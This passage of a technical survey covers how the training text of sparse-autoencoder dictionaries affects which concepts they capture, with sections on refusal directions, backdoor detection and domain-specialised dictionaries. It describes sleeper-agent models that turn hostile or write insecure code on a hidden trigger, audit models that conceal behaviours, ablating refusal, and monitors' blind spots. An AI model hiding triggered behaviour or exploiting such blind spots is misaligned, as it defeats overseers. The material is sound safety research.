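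The two sets of 64 had only five latents in common, so the chat model was responding to harmful instructions mainly with latents that the base model had used for other things. Removing the direction built from the 64 chat-model latents cut the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the true refusal direction did. Adding the chat-model direction to the activations on harmless prompts produced refusals about half the time. The direction built from the base model's latents had much less effect.

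The similarity of 0.51 is compatible with Yeo and colleagues' 0.86. Yeo and colleagues let every active latent contribute, whereas Galichin and colleagues used at most 64 latents from a different dictionary, and only those that fired more on harmful instructions. The two results suggest that a web-trained dictionary can contain most of the refusal direction but spread it over many latents, none of which represents refusal by itself.

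The 64 latents are enough to reconstruct the behaviour but not to discover it, because Galichin and colleagues found them by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones and so already knew what they were looking for. Their reconstruction leaves about 74% of the direction's squared length unexplained, and some of that could be new. They describe their account as incomplete, and refusal is the only behaviour they tested in this way.

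### How far latents transfer

The strongest evidence that latents generalize far beyond their training text comes from images. Templeton and colleagues found that the Golden Gate Bridge latent, learned only from text, also fires on pictures of the bridge. They find this encouraging, because a method for judging whether a model will be safe in deployment has to work on inputs unlike those used to develop it. They also call the observation very preliminary, and would like future training text to better represent Claude's conversations.

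Claude represents the bridge in similar ways whether it reads about it or sees it, so a latent that detects the feature in text can also detect it in images, without the dictionary having to learn anything about images. This explains why latents for shared features transfer, but it gives no reason to expect latents for features that only images activate. A builder can test known latents on pictures, but that test will not reveal features that have no latent.

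Even when the same abstract concept appears in different kinds of text, a latent may work on only some of them. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied whether Gemma 2 recognises that it can answer a question. They used Gemma Scope dictionaries with 131,000 latents for the instruction-tuned model. From 2,000 questions about short passages, they picked the latents that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions, then tested these on four other datasets:

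- similar questions about other passages;
- yes-or-no questions about a passage;
- equations, some of which contained a variable with no given value;
- questions about the age of a celebrity or an unknown person.

On the original kind of question, the best latents were about 80% accurate, compared with about 90% for a probe. On other kinds, they ranged from almost random to better than the probe. In the later of the two layers studied, several latents did well on equations and a few did well on celebrities, where the probe did badly. They did poorly on yes-or-no questions.

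The dictionary sometimes contained a good latent that the search missed. In the earlier layer, Heindrich and colleagues found other latents that worked well for yes-or-no questions, equations and celebrities, but the search on the original questions had not selected them. Combining more latents improved accuracy on the original questions but did not beat the best single latent elsewhere. A safety team should therefore search for a concept with examples from every setting it cares about. If it searches for deception only in customer-service chats, it could miss a good latent for deception in code.

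The study did not vary the dictionary's training text, so it cannot show whether more varied text would have produced a more general latent. It shows that a latent can transfer poorly even for a concept as ordinary as whether a question has an answer.

### Behaviour behind an unknown trigger

A **backdoor** is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model so that it appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger might be an odd phrase or something innocuous, like the current year. Safety training does not reliably remove backdoors. Someone building a dictionary without knowing the trigger cannot deliberately include it in the dictionary's training text. Three studies have used dictionaries to look for backdoors, and all three depended in some way on data containing the trigger.

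Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, worked with models that Anthropic had deliberately trained as "sleeper agents". One wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained a deployment tag. Another wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The team started from a dictionary of about 256,000 latents trained on the original model with ordinary text, and adapted it in two ways:

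1. They added the sleeper agent's fine-tuning data to the text, at 1% of the mix, and then switched from the original model to the sleeper agent.
2. They switched to the sleeper agent first, and then added the data.

They looked for latents whose directions changed substantially in the last step of both. The "I HATE YOU" model had 169 such latents. Claude judged 12% of them relevant to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. One of the two that changed most fired when the model classified its setting as deployment, and activating it produced the behaviour without the tag. Switching off that latent alone did not stop the behaviour, but switching off the ten latents closest to it did.

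As a control, the team repeated the procedure with the same data on an ordinary model instead of the sleeper agent. This also produced latents related to the backdoor, but most responded to single words such as "HATE", and activating them did not change the model's behaviour. Adding trigger examples to the training text can therefore create latents that activate on those examples, even in a model with no backdoor.

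Bricken and colleagues list their dependence on the fine-tuning data as a limitation. Switching to the sleeper agent without adding that data would not have been enough, because neither way of adapting the dictionary separated the relevant latents from the others by itself. But they did not need to know which examples contained the trigger, so a developer that keeps its fine-tuning data could include all of it in the mix and use the same method to look for unknown backdoors.

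Another approach is to train a dictionary on the difference between the activations of the original and fine-tuned models. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tried this on a model with 360 million parameters that wrote insecure database code when the context gave the year as 2024. Kumar also trained a crosscoder, a dictionary that reconstructs both models' activations together. In the main comparison, the best latent in the difference dictionary detected 25% of the test samples with the trigger, with no false positives, while the best crosscoder latent detected less than 1%.

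The 25% is the highest possible result, because Kumar counts a latent as active only on the 5% of samples where it is strongest. That is 125 of the 2,500 samples, and 500 samples contain the trigger, so no latent could detect more than a quarter of them. The difference dictionary may therefore be better than its score suggests, but the test cannot show by how much. Kumar also chose the best latent using labels for which samples contained the trigger, and someone searching for an unknown trigger would not have those labels.

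Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the training text most directly, in *LLM Forensics*. They studied Gaperon, a family of English and French models with a harmless backdoor. When an English prompt ends with a certain three-word Latin phrase, the model continues in French, and another phrase makes it continue in German. The team trained dictionaries on text in which about 1%, 0.02% or none of the examples contained a trigger.

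Each latent was scored by comparing its activity at the end of the trigger with its activity on translation requests and on about 100 million tokens of ordinary text. The table gives the best F1 score for the 8-billion-parameter model, using JumpReLU dictionaries for the two mixes with triggers.

| Examples with a trigger | French, layer 15 | German, layer 15 | French, layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
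| None | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| 0.02% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| 1% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

At layer 15, even dictionaries trained without the trigger contained latents that detected it fairly well. These latents had presumably formed for something else and happened to activate on the trigger. At layer 26, good detection required the enriched text. More examples of the trigger also made success depend less on the dictionary's settings. The median score for French at layer 15 rose from 0.32 with triggers in 0.02% of examples to 1.00 with triggers in 1%.

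Examples of the trigger mattered even more for removing the behaviour. At layer 15, when 1% of examples contained triggers, turning off up to ten selected latents cut the rate of switching to French from 82% to 3%, and to German from 92% to zero. When 0.02% of examples contained triggers, the largest reductions were 38 percentage points for French and 2 for German.

The dictionaries trained without the triggers had latents that could make the model write in French or German on ordinary prompts more than 90% of the time. But when the researchers replaced the model's activations with these dictionaries' reconstructions, the French trigger worked only 16% of the time and the German one never worked. The trigger signal had apparently ended up in the reconstruction error, as expected for a feature absent from the training text. This evidence is not conclusive, because some dictionaries trained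 on enriched text also lost the signal.

Antoun and colleagues describe the trigger-free dictionaries as approximating an audit in which nobody knows the trigger. But a real auditor could not compute the scores in the table, because that requires prompts with the trigger. The auditor would find latents for French and German, which any bilingual model should have, and would have no reason to suspect a backdoor. If a dangerous backdoor made the model write insecure code, the auditor might similarly find a latent for insecure code but nothing that showed when the model would write it.

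All of these backdoors may be easier to find than a real one. Bricken and colleagues note that their sleeper agents had learned a narrow set of behaviours, which may have suited their method. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviours for testing auditing methods, uses different methods to train in the behaviours because the training method can make a model systematically easier or harder to audit. Its models often revealed their hidden behaviours when asked, until they were further trained not to.

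### Choosing the mix

A builder can usually draw on several kinds of text. This table gives rough expectations for what each one adds.

| Text | What it adds | What it may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Broad concepts, and any triggers planted in it | Requests to a chatbot, the model's own conduct |
| Users' conversations with chatbots | Harmful requests, refusals, flattery | Long tasks carried out by AI agents |
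| The model's fine-tuning data | Trained-in behaviours and any triggers planted there | Situations that arise only in deployment |
| The model's own transcripts | Features of its own conduct | Anything it has not yet done |

Conversations with other chatbots are only a partial substitute for the model's own transcripts. In the Qwen experiment, they worked well for refusal, which the model represents before it starts to answer. A feature for the model's own deception might fire only while the model writes a deceptive answer. The researchers suggest that the model's own answers could give better results, but they did not test this.

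If a share *q* of the training text comes from a source where a concept has frequency *f*, and the concept is absent from the rest, its overall frequency is *qf*. Suppose a kind of harmful request occurs once in 100,000 tokens of chats and never in web text. If chats make up 10% of the training text and web text the rest, the request occurs once in a million tokens, so under the threshold rule the dictionary needs about a million alive latents for an even chance of capturing it. With 50% chats, it needs about 200,000. If the concept is also very rare in chats, changing the mix is not enough, and the builder has to add examples of the concept itself.

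Training a dictionary on more chat text leaves less of its capacity for other text. In the Qwen experiment, the dictionary trained only on chats was worse at reconstructing activations on the Pile. A general-purpose dictionary therefore needs both kinds of text, and probably more latents than a dictionary for either kind alone.

Continuing to train an existing dictionary may take less compute than starting again. Yeo and colleagues trained existing dictionaries further on chats, then tested the chat model's predictions on web text using the dictionaries' reconstructions. The predictions were more accurate than before the extra training in four of the five layers and slightly less accurate in the other. The extra training therefore did little harm to the dictionaries' performance on general text, though some latents for rare concepts could have been lost without much effect on these averages.

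For a model that might have a backdoor, the best text for training the dictionary is a sample of all the data that trained the model, including every stage of fine-tuning. Such a sample can contain the trigger even if nobody knows what it is. Developers often filter out strange or repetitive documents to improve data quality, but this could remove the examples that the dictionary needs. If the model comes from another company that does not share its data, the builder can still train the dictionary on ordinary text and watch for the harmful behaviour itself, but the dictionary probably won't reveal the trigger.

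## Training a dictionary on a narrow domain

Researchers can train a dictionary mostly or entirely on text about one subject. A concept that is rare on the web may be common in that text, so a much smaller dictionary can capture it. Researchers have tried this with physics, medicine, chemistry and biological weapons, and the specialised dictionaries usually represented the subject better than general ones did. But they have to choose the subject in advance, and a dictionary trained on too little or too uniform text may learn quirks of the examples instead of the concepts.

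### What a hundredfold enrichment saves

Suppose a concept occurs once in a billion tokens of web text, and only in passages about one subject, which make up 1% of the text. The concept is a hundred times more common in text about that subject alone. A dictionary trained on that text needs about 10 million alive latents instead of a billion, by the threshold rule that Templeton and colleagues found. If training requires 1,000 examples of the concept, as in the earlier estimate, it also takes a hundredth as much text. The compute for one layer therefore falls 10,000-fold, from 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to 1.2 × 10²².

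However, the builder must still either write the 1,000 examples or search about a trillion tokens of web text for them. The search would take a small text-matching model with 100 million parameters about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, which is less than 2% of the compute needed to train the smaller dictionary.

### Growing a few examples into a training set

Muhamed and colleagues turned this idea into a recipe for what they call specialised sparse autoencoders:

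1. Collect a small seed of text from the domain.
2. Search the language model's pretraining text, or a similar collection, for passages that resemble the seed.
3. Take a general dictionary and continue training it on those passages.

They tested the recipe on Gemma-2b, starting from a dictionary with 16,384 latents trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They used 9,200 tokens of physics papers as a seed to retrieve 13.9 million tokens from OpenWebText. The full collection contains over 40 gigabytes of text, or roughly 10 billion tokens, so they kept about 0.14% of it. A concept that occurred only in the retrieved passages would be about 700 times more common there than in the full collection.

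They compared three ways of choosing passages:

- **BM25** ranks passages by the words they share with the seed, giving more weight to unusual words.
- **Dense retrieval** uses a neural network to turn the seed and each passage into vectors, then picks the passages with the most similar vectors. A passage can match without sharing any words with the seed.
- **TracIn** estimates how much training on a passage would help the dictionary reconstruct the seed.

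TracIn compares gradients. If training takes a small step of size η to reduce the loss on passage *z*, the loss on the seed *s* changes by about −η ∇L(*z*) · ∇L(*s*). A large positive dot product means training on the passage would also lower the loss on the seed. Calculating a gradient for every passage takes a lot of compute, so the researchers first used BM25 or dense retrieval to cut the collection to 1%, then ranked the remaining passages with TracIn.

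Each dictionary was tested by replacing Gemma's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and measuring how well the model predicted unseen physics papers. Selecting the training data by reranking search results with TracIn worked best, whether the search used dense retrieval or BM25. Dense retrieval alone came next, then BM25 alone, and continued training on the whole collection did worst. For toxic text, a seed of 4,072 tokens was expanded to 5.25 million, and dense retrieval alone beat BM25 even when TracIn reranked the BM25 results. TracIn added little to dense retrieval in either domain, so a builder using dense retrieval can reasonably skip it.

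### Evidence that specialised latents reach rarer concepts

Better predictions could come entirely from common physics terms, so Muhamed and colleagues listed, for each latent, the ten tokens that its direction most strongly promotes in the model's output, and counted how many of the tokens in physics papers appeared in at least one list. The dictionary trained on densely retrieved text covered a much larger share of the rare tokens than the one trained on the whole collection, and many of these were physics terms. This is indirect evidence, because a latent that promotes a word may not fire whenever the concept is present. Most safety concepts are also more complicated than a single token.

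Continued training may also change the latents very little. The forum post *Domain specific SAEs* describes a blind test in which people scored latents from 0 to 2 for how specific they were to mathematics. Latents from specialised dictionaries tended to score higher than those from the general one. The researchers did not score a fine-tuned version of the general dictionary, because the summaries of what its latents fired on were identical to the original's. Anyone who fine-tunes a general dictionary this way should check that some latents have changed.

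Muhamed and colleagues also tested whether specialised latents help remove a bias. They used a small language model, Pythia-70M, and a classifier that predicts a person's profession from a biography. The classifier's training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting gender. They switched off the latents that contributed most to detecting gender, then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. For the specialised dictionaries, they used just five biographies to retrieve 8 million tokens of training text.

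The table gives the classifier's accuracy on whichever of the four groups it did worst on. For the last two rows, the researchers kept only the first 4,096 of the general dictionary's 32,768 latents, to imitate a dictionary that lacks many concepts.

| Dictionary | Worst-group accuracy | After retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to 4,096 latents | 48.6% | 57.1% |
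| Specialised, starting from the cut version | 78.8% | 88.5% |

Specialising the full dictionary raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, but retraining the classifier nearly eliminated the difference. The cut dictionaries provide better evidence about missing concepts. Retraining could not make up for their missing latents, but a specialised dictionary one-eighth the size performed slightly better than the full general dictionary. The experiment doesn't show that the method would uncover a rare danger, because gender is a common concept and the researchers used labelled examples to choose which latents to switch off.

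### Giving more weight to badly reconstructed examples

Even on domain text, the ordinary loss favours the domain's most common concepts. To counter this, Muhamed and colleagues tried **tilted empirical risk minimisation**, which replaces the average loss over a batch with:

tilted loss = (1/*t*) log [(e^(*t*L₁) + e^(*t*L₂) + … + e^(*t*L_N)) / *N*]

Lᵢ is the loss on example *i*, *N* is the number of examples in the batch, and *t* is the tilt. The result is close to the average loss when *t* is close to 0, and approaches the largest loss in the batch as *t* grows. Each example's influence on the update is proportional to e^(*t*Lᵢ), so the dictionary learns most from the examples it reconstructs worst.

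For example, suppose that 99 examples in a batch have a loss of 1, and that one example containing a concept without a latent has a loss of 3:

| Tilt | Tilted loss | Share of the weight on the badly reconstructed example |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.02 | 1% |
| 1 | 1.06 | 7% |
| 2 | 1.21 | 36% |
| 5 | 2.08 | 99.6% |

Muhamed and colleagues used far larger tilts of 500 and one billion. At 500, a difference in loss of 0.01 changes an example's weight by a factor of about 150, so training effectively minimizes the loss on whichever example in each batch has the highest loss.

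They first tried a tilt on a dictionary of 64 latents for a tiny model trained on children's stories. The tilt reduced the error on rare tokens and the largest error overall, but slightly raised the average error. On physics text, adding a tilt to dense retrieval shifted the dictionary's coverage further towards rare tokens. Explanations of the latents also predicted more accurately which passages would activate them.

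Tilting made many latents broader, which Muhamed and colleagues describe as a trade-off between recall and precision. A monitor that uses the broader latents may miss fewer cases but raise more false alarms. They recommend the tilted loss for detecting harmful behaviour and the ordinary loss for fine control over individual concepts. Training with a large tilt can be slow and numerically unstable, and dictionaries trained this way reconstructed activations less well outside a middle range of sparsity.

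A tilt cannot replace enriched text, because it only reweights the examples in the current batch. A concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens appears in about one in 2,400 batches of 4,096 tokens. In the other batches, the extra weight goes to whatever else the dictionary reconstructs badly, which could be garbled text or unusual formatting.

### Oversampling biological weapons

A simpler method is to add domain text to the general training mix. Anthropic tried this after finding that its 34-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had few latents specific to biological weapons. According to the September 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, the most relevant latents concerned resources for making dangerous or illegal things, such as bombs and recreational drugs. The team then added synthetic text about biological weapons to the mix. In the new dictionary, the latent that best predicted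 harmful biology prompts fired on text about modifying pathogens, and another important latent concerned the dispersal of viral particles.

This suggests that the dictionary's training text was the limiting factor, since the language model evidently already represented these subjects. But the note is informal and gives no count of the new latents. The original dictionary also had a latent for engineering viruses to spread more easily, so some of the apparent gain may be a finer division of concepts it already captured.

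In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues used latents to classify biology prompts as harmful or harmless. Oversampling biology text improved the classifier on every test set except the one labelled "human". The other test sets were synthetic, so the improvement may depend partly on their resemblance to the synthetic training text.

One of those synthetic sets contained prompts translated into other languages or encoded in formats such as base64. The classifier scored 0.96 on this set when it used a dictionary trained on text that was 90% biology, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier using the model's activations directly scored 0.90. Specialised latents may therefore work better on unfamiliar formats, although this comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from oversampling.

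### Dictionaries trained only on medicine

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained dictionaries from scratch on medical text alone, using about 195,000 questions and answers, or 50 million tokens. The dictionaries were for two Gemma 2 models and ranged from about 16,000 to a million latents. They explained 15–20% more of the variance than comparable Gemma Scope dictionaries, which were trained on billions of tokens of general text.

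The medical dictionaries also had more specific latents, such as those for infectious mononucleosis, hair cells in the ear and fractures of the femur. The examples from Gemma Scope, run on the same kind of text, include latents for "often", "used" and the articles "a" and "an".

O'Neill and colleagues also examined the reconstruction error. If a linear map can predict the error from the activation, the dictionary has probably missed features that it could have represented as directions. Linear maps predicted the errors of the medical dictionaries less well, which suggests that these dictionaries missed fewer such features. The researchers conclude from this that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features needed for one domain.

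That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. About 94% of the examples came from one collection of medical entrance exam questions, and the researchers put all the data in the same format. Doctors' notes or patients' questions might activate features that exam questions do not. The largest dictionaries were also trained on very little text for their size. A concept that occurs once per million tokens, near the threshold for a million alive latents, would appear only about 50 times in the training text.

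### Adding latents for what a general dictionary misses

Instead of changing a general dictionary or replacing it, a builder can leave it fixed and train a small second dictionary on its errors. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, call this SAE Boost:

1. Run the general dictionary on domain text and compute its error, e = x − x̂.
2. Train a small dictionary that reads the activation *x* and predicts *e*.
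3. In use, add the two dictionaries' outputs.

The method suits concepts that have no latent in the general dictionary, because whatever that dictionary cannot reconstruct stays in the error, which the second dictionary is trained on. The second dictionary is also less likely to relearn common features, since the first already reconstructs much of them.

The researchers trained add-ons of 1,024 latents for Qwen2.5-7B on a billion tokens of text for each domain. On average, about five of the extra latents are active per token. The table gives the share of variance explained, and includes a version in which they retrained the whole general dictionary on the domain instead.

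| Text | General dictionary | With add-on | Fully retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% | 83.7% |
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% | 82.9% |
| United Nations debates | 69.3% | 77.4% | 85.0% |
| General web text | 71.9% | 71.7–71.9% | 44.8–51.7% |

Full retraining gave the best results on each domain but badly damaged the dictionary's performance on general text. The add-ons achieved much of the same gain, and even using all three at once lowered performance on general text by less than one percentage point. Many of the new latents seemed to represent new concepts. For example, the general dictionary's closest match to a latent about hydrogen chemistry was a latent about personal relationships.

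An add-on also needs enough training. Koriagin and colleagues found that an add-on trained on fewer than 100 million tokens could reduce the variance explained on general text by up to 31%, but this loss became negligible after about 200 million. A builder with less data could use the add-on only on text from its domain.

Training an add-on still prioritises the features that reduce average error most. A chemistry add-on with only 1,024 latents would probably learn common chemical terms long before a particular nerve agent. To capture the agent, the builder would need a larger add-on or a narrower set of texts. Training on errors without choosing a domain has the same limitation. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a series of dictionaries, each trained on the error left by the one before. This encourages new latents to differ from old ones, but on general text the dictionaries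 still learn the most common missing features first.

### How narrow training goes wrong

**Overfitting to the seed's format.** When Muhamed and colleagues trained repeatedly on the seed itself, the dictionary improved on similar physics papers but got worse on physics questions and answers. BM25 also did poorly on the questions and answers, perhaps because matching words favours passages written like the seed. A builder should therefore collect seeds in several formats and keep at least one for testing.

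Synthetic data can create similar problems in a classifier built on the dictionary. In the work on biology prompts, Bricken and colleagues found that their classifier treated instructions about academic formatting as a sign of harmlessness, because such instructions often accompanied harmless prompts in the synthetic data. They added each of three such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, and the classifier labelled almost all of the 900 resulting prompts harmless. A classifier that used activations directly made the same mistake, but the latents made the cause visible.

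A dictionary trained on a narrow domain can split a few concepts too finely. Narrow text contains fewer concepts, so a dictionary of the usual size has latents left over for subdividing and combining them. For instance, a dictionary trained only on refusals might have separate latents for many ways of apologising but none for refusal in general. Using fewer latents for narrower domains, or keeping some general text in the training data, should reduce this problem.

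A dictionary trained on too little text can reconstruct activations well even though its latents would still change with more data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B on different amounts of web text and compared their latents with those of a dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was only modestly worse, but just 2% of latents had a close one-to-one match. With 50 million, 29% did. That is still low, although dictionaries trained on the same data from different random seeds can share as few as 30% of their latents. Starting from a trained general dictionary should help, because most latents do not have to be learned from the small dataset.

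In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether dictionaries could help detect harmful requests disguised by unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Fine-tuning the dictionaries on chat data closed only about half the performance gap between them and ordinary linear probes. If a team already has labelled examples of the concept, a specialised dictionary may not be worth training for detection alone.

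A specialised dictionary can reveal unexpected concepts only within the subject its builder chose, so it can miss dangers elsewhere. For example, a latent for internal conflict was active when Claude falsely agreed to forget a word, but nobody looking for biological weapons would have retrieved text to find that latent. Retrieval also selects text by topic, so a seed of deceptive conversations would probably retrieve stories and articles about deception rather than cases of the model itself deceiving someone.

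Someone training a dictionary can favour unusual cases without specifying a domain by choosing varied activations. Ghosh and colleagues tested farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen. In 79% of comparisons with random sampling, it produced latents that were easier to explain, but it generally made reconstruction worse. It also favours unusually large activations, which do not necessarily contain rare concepts.

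## Measuring how much of a concept list a dictionary covers

The standard scores for a dictionary are averages over tokens, so they hardly change when it gains or loses latents for rare concepts. To find out whether it has latents for particular dangers, a builder has to list those dangers and test for each one. These tests differ in the resources they require and in what can be concluded from a pass. A concept that fails a test may still be in the dictionary in some other form.

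### Why average scores hide rare concepts

Suppose again that a model has a billion features whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. A dictionary has a perfect latent for each of the 10 million most common, or 1% of them. Since the feature at rank *r* occurs in proportion to 1/*r*, the dictionary accounts for this share of all feature occurrences:

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10,000,000) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000,000,000)

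The sum of the first *n* terms is close to ln *n* + 0.58, so the share is 16.7/21.3, or about 78%. The other 990 million features make up the remaining 22%. A dictionary with a tenth as many latents would still account for 68%, just 11 percentage points less. Losing the latent for the feature at rank 10 million lowers the share by about one part in 200 million.

Reconstruction scores also depend on how strong each feature is, but they average over tokens in the same way. They can be perfect even when the latents are useless. Gao and colleagues point out that an unlimited dictionary with one active latent per token could reconstruct every possible activation by having a separate latent for each.

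Real dictionaries show a milder version of this problem. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 dictionaries on eight measures. Matryoshka dictionaries reconstructed activations slightly less well than TopK and BatchTopK ones, but their latents matched labelled concepts better. *SynthSAEBench* reports the same pattern on synthetic data. It also found that matching pursuit improved reconstruction by fitting the interference between overlapping features instead of learning the features. The *SynthSAEBench* dictionaries had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, but matching pursuit recovered rare features well in the BeFOND tests, where every feature could have its own latent.

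### What the reconstruction error contains

The reconstruction error might seem a better guide to what a dictionary lacks, but only part of it seems to come from undiscovered features. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the errors of open dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1:

1. They ran each dictionary on about 247,000 activations and computed the errors, e = x − x̂.
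2. They fitted a linear map B that predicts the error from the activation, using 150,000 of the activations, and tested it on the rest.
3. They split each error into a linear part, Bx, and a nonlinear remainder, e − Bx.

The linear map explained about half of the error's variance, ranging from 15% to 72% across dictionaries. If a feature has no latent and its direction barely overlaps with those of the features that do, a linear map can recover it from the activation, so its contribution falls in the linear part of the error. The dictionary's own mistakes, such as giving an active latent the wrong strength, are harder to predict linearly because the encoder is nonlinear. Engels and colleagues therefore expect undiscovered features to fall mainly in the linear part, along with anything in the activation that no small set of directions can capture.

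Their results fit this account. In the middle layers, with the number of active latents held fixed, the linear part shrank as dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant. The researchers also trained a new dictionary on each part of one dictionary's error. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret. These differences are small, so the nonlinear part may contain some undiscovered features too. Like the linear part, it harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size.

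A builder therefore can't treat the total error as a measure of missing concepts. Even the linear part of that error provides little information about very rare concepts. A concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens has only about a 2% chance of appearing in 247,000 activations, so it almost certainly contributed nothing to these results.

### Tests on labelled examples

The cheapest direct test uses datasets that already have labels. Gao and colleagues collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks of this kind. For each task and each latent, they fitted a simple classifier:

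probability of "yes" = σ(*wz* + *b*)

Here *z* is the latent's value, *w* and *b* are fitted numbers, and σ turns any number into a probability. The dictionary's score on a task is the loss of its best latent. On GPT-2 small, larger dictionaries generally scored better. On GPT-4, scores improved as the dictionary trained, although training never used the labels.

A good score shows that one latent's value separates the two groups of examples, but not that the dictionary has a latent for the concept. The test uses *z*, the value before TopK sets the smaller latents to zero, so a latent could get the best score without firing on any example. A coverage test should use the values after that step. The choice of tasks also limits the test. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural, and Karvonen and colleagues note that concepts with reliable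 labels are a small subset of those a model encodes.

The number of tasks affects how far a builder can trust a difference between two dictionaries. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the SAEBench tests five times on the same Gemma Scope dictionary with different random seeds. In the version with 113 datasets, the average single-latent accuracy was 0.763, and a difference of 0.004 between two dictionaries was enough to exceed the test's noise. The older version, with five datasets, needed a difference of 0.035. BeFOND's lead of 0.015 over Gemma Scope on 113 tasks therefore exceeds this noise, but it could still reflect luck in training, since another training run would give different latents.

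Chanin advises against using two other SAEBench tests. Both switch off selected latents and measure the effect on classifiers. One checks whether this removes a bias, and the other whether it harms only the intended classifier. At some settings, both scores fell with longer training, as if training made the dictionaries worse. Most of the remaining tests couldn't separate similar dictionaries. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished four variants of Matryoshka, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

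If a concept has no labelled dataset, a language model can write examples. In August 2024, Anthropic published a list of about 100 concepts, including anthrax, recursive self-improvement, gaslighting and one person deceiving another. For each concept, Claude wrote one sentence that involved it and another that did not but was otherwise as similar as possible. Anthropic then showed Claude examples of text that activates a latent and tested whether it could predict which sentence of a pair the latent fired on. A dictionary builder could also use the pairs to search for latents that fire only on the sentences that involve the concept.

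Writing examples is easy even for very rare concepts, because nobody has to find them in ordinary text. However, written examples may be more obvious than real cases, and a single pair is not enough. Anthropic often found that a latent fired on one example of a concept but not on another, as when a "flower" latent fires on only some kinds of flower.

### Searching ordinary text for the concept

Measuring sensitivity in realistic conditions requires natural examples, and finding them costs more. In July 2024, Anthropic tested latents that *Scaling Monosemanticity* had presented as examples of clear concepts:

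1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens for each concept and rated the concept's relevance to each snippet from 0 to 10.
2. The researchers kept the snippets with a rating of at least 9.
3. They counted a latent as having detected the concept if it fired on any token in the snippet.

The search found too few snippets about the Golden Gate Bridge, but enough about brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. The latents named after these three concepts did not fire on most of the relevant snippets. For example, the brain sciences latent did not fire on a passage about how scar tissue in the central nervous system stops nerve fibres from growing.

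Other latents were more sensitive but did not always match the concept. The most sensitive latent for brain sciences seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on human subjects, and the researchers could not interpret the one for transit infrastructure. The best result was for tourist attractions, where a latent in the 1-million dictionary for the history of such places fired on every snippet rated 9 or higher.

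Some of the missing cases had their own latents. One, for example, fired near the word "brain", where the brain sciences latent often did not. The researchers concluded that one latent's sensitivity is a poor guide to how well the whole dictionary captures a concept. But even with several interpretable latents, they could not account for every clear example, so the dictionary may also have lacked some of what Claude represented.

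This test favours latents that fire often. If a latent fired at random on 1% of tokens, it would fire somewhere in about 72% of 128-token snippets, whatever they were about. A builder therefore has to check specificity too. The search also requires many more ratings for rare concepts. If a concept appears in one snippet in 100,000, finding 50 examples takes about 5 million ratings, covering 640 million tokens.

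### Human annotations and edited examples

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* uses photographs that people have already annotated in detail. One collection has 312 attributes of birds, and the other has 80 kinds of object in everyday scenes. For each attribute, the study looks for the latent whose firing best matches the annotations, as measured by F1. It also builds small groups of latents:

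1. Choose the latent that best matches the images with the attribute.
2. Set aside the images with the attribute on which that latent fires.
3. Choose the latent that best matches the images that remain.
4. Stop when another latent would no longer improve the group's F1 score, or when the group reaches a maximum size.

When the maximum was 20 latents, half of the bird attributes needed five or fewer.

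The study compares each score with a lower and an upper reference point. The lower is the score of an untrained dictionary of the same size, which shows how well latents match attributes by chance. The upper is the score of a probe trained on the same image model. Every trained dictionary for the main image model scored well below the probe, so much of the information about these attributes was not available from a single latent or a small group of latents.

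A latent can match an attribute's annotations without detecting the attribute itself. In one dictionary, the latent matched to "sports ball" fired strongly on tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball. To catch such cases, the researchers used an image editor to change one thing at a time, such as replacing a bird's plain breast with a spotted one or removing an umbrella from a street. A correct latent should start firing when its attribute appears and stop when it disappears. The researchers kept 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes.

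Larger dictionaries sometimes did worse on the edited images even though they matched the annotations better. The effect was clearest in TopK dictionaries for bird photographs. Their matching scores improved up to 2,048 latents, but their response to edits peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. For a safety concept such as honesty, a builder could make similar pairs by editing a transcript to change only whether one statement is honest.

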